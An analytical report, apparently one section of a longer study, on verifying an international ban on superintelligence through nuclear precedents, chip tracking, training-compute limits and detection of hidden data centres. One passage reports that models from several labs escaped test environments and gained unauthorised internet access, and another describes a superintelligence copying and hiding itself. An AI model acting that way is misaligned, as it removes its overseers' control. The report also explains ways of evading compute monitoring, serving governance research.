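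Iran's programme was larger, more dispersed and under close watch. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of the month. Iran signed a new inspection agreement in Cairo that September but declared it void in November. These dates come from a report by Grossi, published by the Iranian site Tabnak.

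A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the fighting wound down in April. In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

The largest loss has been inspectors' knowledge of Iran's nuclear material. Before the 2025 attack, they visited Iranian facilities almost daily. By November 2026, they could not verify the state or location of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* in The Business Times. At 60% enrichment, this stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, but it had been unable to check this material for seventeen months.

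In April, IAEA head Rafael Grossi thought most of Iran's uranium stockpile was probably still at Isfahan, Israel National News (2026) reported. Isfahan is also the presumed site of an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to see the plant the next day, but the bombing prevented the visit. Weiss (2026) reported in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* that nobody from the agency had ever visited the plant or confirmed where it is.

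The strikes destroyed equipment. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Grossi had seen no sign by October 2026 that Iran had tried to repair the bombed facilities, and Iran has not tested a weapon. But Iranian officials accuse the agency of giving Israel a justification for attacking, and they refuse access to the damaged sites until the war ends permanently. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, concludes that American and Israeli efforts to destroy the programme or end it through negotiation have not succeeded so far.

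The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites the June 2025 strike on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent for enforcing a ban on superintelligence. The strike shows that governments will use force to stop a weapon that does not yet exist. It also shows that a state may respond by shutting out inspectors, after which nobody can tell how much the strike achieved. A government that expects to be bombed over what inspectors find has a reason to refuse inspection from the start.

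### From the nuclear record to an annual failure rate

Four countries acquired nuclear weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. India exploded a device in 1974, South Africa had a bomb by around 1980, Pakistan had one by the late 1980s, and North Korea tested one in 2006. Israel is not counted because it probably had its first weapons by 1967. Four countries in 56 years is an average of one every 14 years, or an annual rate of about 7.1%.

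If each of these failures had been fatal, humanity would have a 48% chance of lasting ten years at that rate and a 2.5% chance of lasting fifty, according to the survival formula. A 90% chance of lasting fifty years requires an annual risk of at most 0.21%, so the nuclear regime's failure rate was about 34 times too high to meet that standard.

India, South Africa and Pakistan were outside the treaty when they built their bombs, so it is fair to exclude them when measuring how well the treaty restrained its members. Counting only North Korea gives one failure in 56 years, or 1.8% a year, and at that rate a 41% chance of going fifty years without a failure. An estimate for superintelligence should include states outside the treaty, because an unaligned AI would be as dangerous if a non-member built it as if a member did.

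With only four events, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere between about 2% and 18% a year. Even the bottom of that range is roughly nine times too high. Only one country has acquired the bomb since 1990, a rate of 2.8% a year, so the regime may have improved.

None of this makes non-proliferation a failure on its own terms. Kennedy's warning implied at least eleven new nuclear powers between 1963 and 1975, but only three emerged. It is unclear how much of the difference was due to policy, but far fewer governments could start a nuclear war than he had feared. If the first breach is fatal, however, reducing eleven breaches to three can at most delay the disaster. The achievement also looks less secure now. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and that year's conference to review the NPT ended without an agreed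 document, Perry World House notes.

### How chips and models differ from uranium and bombs

The nuclear rate can't be applied directly to AI, because differences between the two technologies could make a breach more or less likely. Researchers at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) compared inspection regimes across 33 arms control treaties and expect that an AI treaty would need a hybrid of the existing inspection models.

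Both technologies have a physical bottleneck. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and training a leading model needs advanced chips. This is the best argument for the comparison, and plans for chip tracking rely on it. But physics fixes roughly how much plutonium a bomb takes, so the IAEA could set a threshold of 8 kg and keep it for decades. Nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would take, and better methods keep reducing the amount needed for a given level of ability. Inspectors would have to guess a threshold for chips and then keep lowering it.

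The comparison is weakest when it comes to copying. Khan stole designs, and everyone who used them still had to build thousands of centrifuges and feed them with uranium. Pakistan needed more than a decade, and Libya never succeeded. Somebody who steals the parameters of a trained model has the finished product and can pass on perfect copies. Each additional bomb needs more uranium, so a nuclear inspector who discovers a violation late may still be able to stop the second bomb. An additional copy of a model needs only storage and chips to run it.

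The nuclear treaty could separate civilian from military use because the materials differ. Ordinary power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 3–5%, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion. The European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) said in 2026 that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% had "no credible civilian justification", so possessing it was itself evidence of a military purpose. With AI, the same chips in the same building can serve a chatbot, a drug company or a forbidden training run.

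A finished warhead emits radiation that instruments can detect. *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (Help Net Security, 2026) recounts how inspectors under the American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which used an identical first stage. A model's parameters give no comparable sign of what the model will do. The visible part of an AI programme is the data centre, with its power lines and cooling plant, so *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concentrates on AI development that relies on thousands of chips. Large training runs may be easier to find than an underground centrifuge hall, but that advantage disappears if developers come to need only a small cluster.

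Governments built the nuclear arsenals and have kept them under tight state control, whereas private companies build most advanced AI, and faster than governments can regulate it. Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, and Chris LaRoche make this point in a *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval Politika (2026) relayed in Russian. They add that nuclear technology has relatively few uses, while AI is entering almost every industry. A company has no army and must obey its government's laws, which ought to make it easier to stop than a state. But it has customers and investors who lose money when it stops, and they can lobby the government meant to restrain it.

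If a country builds nuclear weapons despite non-proliferation, deterrence still discourages it from using them. North Korea has had the bomb for twenty years and has not used it, because its leaders expect retaliation. Retaliation could not deter a superintelligence that its builders no longer controlled. The *If Anyone Builds It* website is more hopeful about prevention, arguing that leaders do not seek their own destruction, so a government that understood that superintelligence would kill its own people too would not want to break a ban. If every government believed this, attempts could be far rarer than with nuclear weapons, which protect whoever owns them. But leaders would have to be convinced before anyone had seen the danger, and a government that thought it could control a superintelligence would want it even more than the bomb.

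Finally, a nuclear weapon stays in storage until someone orders it moved or used. An unaligned superintelligence could copy itself, hide or acquire more computers without an order, so a violation could keep growing even after whoever committed it wanted to stop. Present systems offer weak evidence of this risk. Panda and LaRoche mention recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that their models had left test environments and gained unauthorised internet access. They consider it unclear what these incidents mean, and the damage was limited.

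### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that no technical expert had calculated either number. Each government chose its number based on how much doubt it would tolerate, and the Soviets weighed that doubt against the opportunities inspections would give for espionage. Other disputes also remained, and the talks failed. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive verification, and both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

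Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, expects the same conflict over AI. He gives the example of an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. To check that a run stayed below the limit, monitors might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the work. They could then learn how quickly the monitored country can mobilise its computers, which facilities serve national security and how a leading laboratory organises its research.

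Daley thinks better technology could help inspectors learn more while seeing less, but could also expose secrets, because the AI tools that spot a forbidden run can also extract confidential information from harmless-looking data. A series of summary reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially when combined with satellite images, power use and job advertisements. Future tools might extract still more from stored records.

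A government that fears spying will release less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can cite that doubt to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. "A technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement," he writes.

He proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected party can check what information leaves the building, and testing beforehand how much each method reveals. Whether this would work against a hostile state is, he says, conjecture. He also notes that scientists spent two decades developing and testing the verification methods later used in the comprehensive test-ban treaty, a pace he thinks is too slow for AI.

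Daley describes a mechanism but does not measure its strength, which would depend on how governments weigh their secrets against the danger. He considers a modest agreement that gives both sides warning while development continues. Governments that feared extinction might give up many more secrets, and a full halt would leave fewer training methods worth stealing. But the military and intelligence work in the same data centres would remain secret, so even a government that wanted the halt could refuse inspectors there.

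### Planning for the worst case

If verification always leaves some doubt, governments need a rule for handling it. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) advises AI researchers that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. He observes that the graver a technology's possible consequences, the harder it is for governments to ignore the worst case. American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike, and uncertainty about an adversary's capabilities encourages costly choices. He also thinks politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. On this view, verification should make a rival's conduct clear enough that governments can stop assuming the worst, and demanding certainty defeats that purpose.

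In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies would not accept the remaining doubt, so they invaded that month, and they found no such programme either. If the states enforcing a mechanism against superintelligence treated every unexplained data centre as a fatal threat, they could start wars of this kind repeatedly.

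But the advice comes from a field where governments can survive a mistake. If inspectors miss a few warheads, the other side still has its own arsenal, and the IAEA's standard concerns enough material for a single bomb. With superintelligence, the worst case accounts for nearly all of the expected harm and is the reason for having a mechanism, so planners can't leave it out.

Panda's argument does hold against rejecting an agreement for being imperfect. Suppose the annual failure rate would be 5% without an agreement and 1% with an imperfect one. Humanity's chance of lasting fifty years would rise from 8% to 61%. A 61% chance is dreadful, but refusing the agreement because it falls short of 90% would still be a mistake, unless signing it led governments to stop looking for anything better or to relax their own intelligence work.

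Negotiators can also consider the worst case when they set the limits. If a treaty forbids even training runs far smaller than any that could be dangerous, inspectors can miss a modest violation and still have time to catch the next. Small cheating would then be as survivable as it is in nuclear arms control, and inspectors could judge the evidence as calmly as Panda recommends. The margin for error depends on how far the legal limit is below the point of danger, and nobody knows where that point is.

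## Limits on training and the tracking of AI chips

Nearly every proposal for detecting forbidden AI projects would have inspectors count the chips used to train AI models, much as nuclear inspectors weigh plutonium. Developers need data, algorithms and computing power to make a model. People can copy data and algorithms without leaving much trace, but computing power requires expensive machines that take up space and draw electricity.

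The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, written by independent scientists, gives five reasons for starting verification with computing power. Leading models need huge amounts of it, and the amount used in training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Large data centres are easy to detect. Suppliers can withhold chips from a buyer, which nobody can do with a published algorithm. Engineers can measure what chips can do. Finally, few companies make or own chips in quantity, so verification would need the consent of only a few players. This last advantage is the least secure, since a government that dislikes the system has a reason to build its own chip industry.

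### From the lithography machine to the data centre

An AI chip passes through several hands before it trains anything, and inspectors could count something at each stage.

| Stage | Who does it | What inspectors could count |
|---|---|---|
| Making the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | Only ASML, in the Netherlands | Every machine, from sale to scrapping |
| Designing the chip | Mostly Nvidia | Orders sent to the factory |
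| Fabricating the processor | Mostly TSMC, in Taiwan | Silicon wafers processed and working chips cut from them |
| Making high-bandwidth memory, which feeds the processor with data | Two or three companies | Memory sold, and to whom |
| Packaging, testing and server assembly | Specialist firms | Finished chips and their serial numbers |
| Running the data centre | Cloud companies, AI developers, governments | Installed chips and the power they draw |

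TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Scher and colleagues add that most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably runs in only two or three plants. These plants also make phone processors, but inspectors could recognise AI chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices.

Inspectors can check counts from different stages of production against one another. An H100 carries 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. If the memory makers had delivered enough for 1.1 million such chips and the packaging plants reported only a million, inspectors would ask where the remaining memory went. A cheat would have to falsify the records of several companies in several countries so that they all agreed.

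Inspectors counting chips at factories would need access in China as well as Taiwan, because China's domestic industry already produces some notable AI chips. Taiwan, where most of the chips are made, could probably not sign as an ordinary member because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the special arrangement with the United States and the IAEA under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections. Factory counts also cover only new chips, so governments would need other ways to find those already sold.

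### The rules in the draft agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues contains a detailed set of rules for training and chips. It sorts training runs by size.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

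In the middle band, the developer must submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP before starting a run. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques from an approved list. A technical body set up by the agreement can ask for copies of the partly trained model and stop the run if it sees worrying abilities. The body can also grant exemptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

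The limits on training depend on separate rules for hardware. The unit is the H100-equivalent, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared site, meaning a data centre that its owner has reported and opened to inspection. Chips form a group if they are in the same place, have fast links between them or work together on one task. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each in one building would exceed the threshold. A separate limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory per group is meant to make it harder to spread a forbidden training run over many small groups.

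Owners of large data centres could keep their chips and leave them where they are. Owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them into a larger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each government would have 120 days to compile a register of all its groups of chips above the cap, and would update it at least every 90 days. It would announce any transfer of chips two weeks ahead and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body had certified their destruction, so that nobody could keep working chips off the register by reporting them as broken.

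Monitoring would follow new chips from the factory through packaging and sale to installation at a declared site. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Member states could usually buy chips from one another, but sales of chip-making machines would need the consent of every member of the governing council, initially the United States and China. Scher and colleagues propose stricter rules for the machines because chips last only a few years, while a country that bought the machines and then left the agreement could keep making chips for many years. The council could also limit annual production to prevent members from stockpiling chips before leaving.

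Inspectors would then continuously monitor what the chips at declared sites were doing. If the inspectors could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

### What sixteen chips can train

A worked example shows how the cap on chips relates to the limits on training. Suppose that a real training run achieves 40% of an H100's peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, because chips spend time waiting for data. Sixteen H100s then perform

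16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

At that rate they need about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and 18 days to reach 10²². Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and lower-precision arithmetic that doubles the chip's speed. Under these less favourable assumptions, the times fall to two years and 7.3 days. The next table uses the first set of assumptions and varies the number of chips.

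| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 4 weeks | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 4 weeks |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

The chip cap achieves its main purpose because few people would run half a million dollars' worth of chips for years to break the 10²⁴ training limit once. If the cap were as high as 1,000 chips, anyone could complete a forbidden run in a month without being subject to inspection.

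The cap achieves much less below 10²⁴ FLOP. The owner of 16 chips could complete about 20 runs of 10²² FLOP every year without inspection. The reporting requirement for larger runs would therefore depend on small owners' honesty or on informants. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained at that scale have so far appeared innocuous. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in 2026, compares 16 H100s to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so capable researchers would be among those able to train models without inspection.

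The rule on further training has a more serious gap. The rule exists because the parameters of many powerful models are already public and cannot be recalled, but governments might still stop people from improving them much. Yet 16 uninspected chips would pass the 10²³ limit in about six months, or in 73 days on the less favourable assumptions. Someone with a downloaded model and a legal set of chips could break the rule in private. Scher and colleagues say that the technical body might have to lower the cap to eight chips, which would double these times but still leave private violations possible.

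Small groups could also combine their chips. Sixty owners with 16 chips each would have 960, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month if working over the internet did not slow them down. The draft forbids this, along with research on methods that would make it practical. How much speed they would lose is uncertain, but in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues plan for the case in which training across scattered data centres works almost as well as training in one.

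The same arithmetic shows how accurate chip tracking must be. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that Nvidia was on course to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If a thief had taken one in a thousand of these chips, they would have had 1,500 to 2,000, enough to complete a forbidden training run in two to three weeks. Chip tracking therefore has to be more accurate than a shop's stock control, for which losing one item in a thousand would be a very good result.

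Developers passed the proposed training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP some time ago. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the limit. About 30 had taken more than ten times the limit, and the first of those was GPT-4 in 2023. The draft sets the limit below the state of the art to allow for better methods and for uncertainty about where the danger begins. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of large ships, but the draft would let people go on using the models that are already above the limit.

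### Checking a declared site without reading its secrets

Once the chips are at a declared site, inspectors have to establish what the owner does with them. Baker and colleagues divide this into three questions: whether the owner described the work truthfully, whether the work follows the rules, and whether the chips did any work the owner didn't declare. A chatbot company will not want to answer these questions by handing its code to a rival government, and the operators of a military data centre will be even less willing.

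Some checks would reveal very little about a company's models. Chips in training have to exchange far more data with one another than chips that run a finished model for users. If inspectors made a company connect its chips with slow cables, it could still answer its customers' questions but could not carry out a large training run. The inspectors would have to check and monitor the cables, but would never need to see the model. Scher and colleagues caution that this approach depends on the training methods of 2025.

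A site that is allowed to train needs a more elaborate procedure. Harack and colleagues describe one that works roughly as follows.

1. While the chips work, devices at the site produce "cryptographic commitments" to the code, data and parameters in use. A commitment is a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the data but no longer matches if someone changes the data later.
2. The owner gives the commitments to the inspectors and keeps the data.
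3. When the inspectors want to check a piece of work, the owner sends the data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre, which the rival governments have built together and guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the earlier commitment and test whether the work complied with the rules. The inspectors can keep the content of their tests secret too.
5. Only the result leaves the building, in the simplest case a "pass" or "fail".

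One way to check an owner's record of a training run is to repeat part of the computation. A run consists of many small steps, so inspectors can start from a saved copy of the partly trained model, repeat some steps and compare the results with the record. Suppose 5% of the record is false and repeating a false segment always exposes it. If inspectors repeat 50 segments chosen at random, they have a 92% chance of catching the fraud. If only 1% of the record is false, the chance falls to 39%, and they would need to repeat about 230 segments to reach 90%. In practice, a repeated computation matches the original only approximately, and a skilled cheat might forge a record that passes the test even though the chips never did the work. Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries among the unsolved problems.

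Repeating the declared work cannot reveal undeclared work on the same chips. To detect that, Baker and colleagues propose using power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computation the chips did in total, which inspectors would compare with what the owner declared. A site with 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 10²⁵ operations a month. If the estimate can be wrong by 10%, the owner could hide 10²⁴ operations every month, which is an entire forbidden run. With an error of 1%, hiding the same run would take ten months, but a site ten times as large could still do it in one. Baker and colleagues think that external sensors suit agreements in which a small undeclared fraction does not matter much. Under the draft's low limits it would matter a great deal, at least in the biggest data centres, so verification there would have to rely mainly on slow cables and resident inspectors.

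AI chips could also report how they are used. Many already have "secure boot", which lets a chip start only with approved system software, and some have "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed program on their private data without either seeing the other's. With both, a chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data it had used. A more ambitious version would block forbidden computations. Either approach would be far more precise than measuring from outside, but only if the owner, who has physical access to the chip for years, cannot break its protections.

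Security features built into chips have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore see advantages in attaching separate devices to existing chips, such as power sensors or "network taps" that record samples of the traffic between chips. Both sides could examine a simple device closely, but not a leading AI chip. However, keeping margins of error small might require a device for every chip, and the most thorough taps would require a redesign of the proprietary hardware that connects the chips.

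### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are further along than the rest because the United States wants them for another purpose, stopping the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. In the usual design, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes to arrive. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but to make it seem closer he would have to extract the key and use it in a machine near the server.

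Developers have demonstrated the technique on H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary in favour of such checks. But the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the proposed tracking rules were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff privately told him that chip tracking was feasible, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia has not confirmed this. It has since announced that some cloud companies outside the United States must use its location technology, according to *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard.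 That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for cooperative customers, though it proves little about a state that is determined to cheat.

As of early December 2026, no American law required location checks on AI chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page. In December, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on that year's version.

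The Chip Security Act would leave a lot to officials. The March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips and lets it choose among several, including location signals and "periodic on-site audits". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners can move incriminating chips before an audit they expect. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors learned the same thing long ago. The department could still order surprise audits, since the text does not rule them out.

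The act's scope is a bigger limitation for preventing superintelligence. The act covers exported chips but not those in American data centres, where much of the most advanced training takes place. A location check also cannot show who is using a chip or for what. Some Chinese companies already rent Nvidia chips in other countries, and those chips would pass any location check. Scher and colleagues prefer in-person inspections, because an owner can defeat remote checks by not installing the new software.

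### How ready the methods are

The methods differ widely in how close they are to use.

| Method | State in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registers and counts on site | Usable now, but no treaty requires them | Do not show what the chips are doing |
| Location checks | Demonstrated; Nvidia is introducing its own version | Stolen keys, and chips that stop answering |
| Confidential computing | Built into some leading chips; the UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot | Probably not secure against states |
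| Repeating samples of a computation | Research | Forged records |
| Power sensors and network taps | Research; engineers have yet to design or select suitable devices | Imprecision, and the number of devices needed |
| Chips or servers that refuse forbidden work | Research | Tampering, and abuse by whoever controls the lock |
| Neutral data centre | Proposal | Rival governments must build and guard it together |

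The research entries rest mainly on three studies from 2025, whose estimates support very different conclusions. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing if states adopted them today, but that five years of serious effort would make verification possible. They think engineers might design and build separate monitoring devices within several months, but say the cost and time of installing them everywhere are unknown. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to overcome every difficulty they identified, but they expect that determined states could circumvent the technical methods until research has made substantial progress. Methods that rely on people, such as interviews and rewards for whistleblowers, could start sooner. The UN Scientific Advisory Board asked experts about verification hardware that rival states could trust, and their answers ranged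 from two years and tens of millions of dollars to totally impossible.

The three studies share contributors, so they provide less support than three independent studies would. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Oxford report and the report by Baker and colleagues. Aaron Scher co-wrote the Oxford report and the draft agreement. Brundage, Scher, Baker, Harack and Trager all took part in the expert discussion behind the UN brief. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but one group's optimism may account for much of the similarity in the studies' conclusions.

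Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of chips for months, whereas the draft would require inspectors to supervise every group of more than 16 chips. Even if all the problems they list were solved, the smaller declared sites might still lack affordable checks. The Oxford report does allow for small data centres, so its estimate is more relevant here, but its five years begin only when governments make a serious effort. In 2026 MIRI still placed early research on verification in the first stage of a process that the United States and China have yet to begin.

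A treaty could take effect before better verification methods were ready, if governments accepted the loss of some useful computing. Inspectors can already confirm that a chip is switched off or has only slow connections, and the draft relies on this as its fallback. Better technology would reduce the loss by letting more chips run, with fewer inspectors in the building.

### Whether FLOP measures danger

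Even if inspectors can count operations, critics can object that the count is a poor measure of danger. A FLOP limit catches harmless large models and can miss a dangerous smaller one trained on better data or with cleverer methods. A developer can also improve a finished model with a little further training, or by letting it compute for longer on each question. Baker and colleagues make the general point that confirming a run stayed below a limit does not show that the limit serves its purpose.

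Scher and colleagues agree with much of this and say they would prefer to limit what a model can do. But they argue that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and that testing it afterwards is too late if the result is dangerous, whereas the number of training operations can be known in advance. Harmless large models could receive exemptions. The technical body would test new models and adjust the limits. In an emergency its director could change them at once, though either the United States or China could cancel the change after thirty days. Arms control has used crude numerical limits before. A 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, even though slightly smaller bombs are also dangerous.

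A low limit on training works well for new models trained from scratch, where no better measure is available and a low limit leaves some margin for error. But it does not restrain models trained before it took effect, and these might help people find better methods or evade inspectors. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that it was not obvious that existing models could substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. They warn that once models can, governments will also have to supervise how people use them, which is much harder to verify than training and might prove impossible.

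## Detecting hidden chips and secret projects

Inspectors at a declared site can learn a great deal about the chips there, but nothing about undeclared chips elsewhere. A government determined to cheat would probably keep some of its chips off the register and run a secret project on them, much as nuclear violators hid parts of their programs.

The danger depends on the number of hidden chips rather than their share of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If inspectors accounted for 99% of them, about 200,000 would still be missing. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100 in real use, those chips could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, in three and a half hours. If the world's stock grew to 200 million chips, inspectors who still found 99% would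 miss two million.

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that are not monitored. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first of these to fail as dangerous systems come to need less computing, because smaller sites leave fewer signs. But if governments control all new chip production, they have to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began, and a violator could not replace chips that broke.

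### Following the chips

Inspectors would begin with chip makers' records, which show how many chips were made and usually who bought them. They could then subtract the chips at declared sites and ask the buyers about the rest. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold another 1.1 million, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work would leave about a million chips unexplained, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

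A government could know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15% of the chips. A government could locate more, because the catalogue deliberately leaves out smaller sites and a government could demand records that outside researchers never see. Even so, turning a list of owners into a list of addresses would be a large job, and it would depend on owners telling the truth.

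The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but many have been smuggled in. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's computing capacity and 3% of the world's.

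Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first started from indictments and news reports, which describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing. To account for undetected cases, Epoch AI assumed that investigators notice between 10% and 80% of the smuggling, with 25% as the middle value, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the volume each handles, and gave 700,000. The two results are close, but both rely heavily on the same journalism, and some of the same chips probably appear in both. The newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000, well inside Epoch AI's range.

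Two cases make up most of the known total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. In the other case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. A treaty's inspectors would make the same kind of stock check, which in this case revealed a gap of 50,000 chips but not where they went. The allegations remain largely unproven in court. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade networks, added in September that Megaspeed's tangled ownership may have links to China. It also identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth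 about $13.4 million, or only about 450 chips at $30,000 each. Investigators who trace single shipments evidently see a very small part of the trade.

Buyers also leave traces. A Bloomberg investigation, reported by The Decoder, found plans for 39 data centres in western China that would use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. The project documents include no explanation of how the owners would get the chips. An American official responsible for export controls treated smuggling as an established fact, while Nvidia's chief executive said there was no evidence of diversion.

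A treaty might do better than export controls. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, and the Chinese government has no reason to help American investigators. Under a treaty, both governments would have promised to hand over records. Many smuggled chips are also probably in ordinary data centres, which China would have to declare and satellites could photograph. On the other hand, grey-market sellers have to advertise, which is how journalists found them, and a state project would not. The smuggling figures show that hundreds of thousands of chips can leave the legal supply chain while a major government is trying to prevent it, but not how many a government could then conceal from a serious search.

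### Looking for the building

Almost all the power that chips draw turns into heat, which the building must get rid of. Scher and Thiergart (2025) calculate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts (MW). The next table combines such figures with the time a site would need for a forbidden training run, assuming the same speed per chip as before.

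| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | What analysts could notice from above | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 130 MW | A large cooling plant | 7 hours | 9½ months |
| 10,000 | 10–13 MW | Cooling equipment too big for the building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket | 4 weeks | 79 years |
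| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 9½ months | 790 years |

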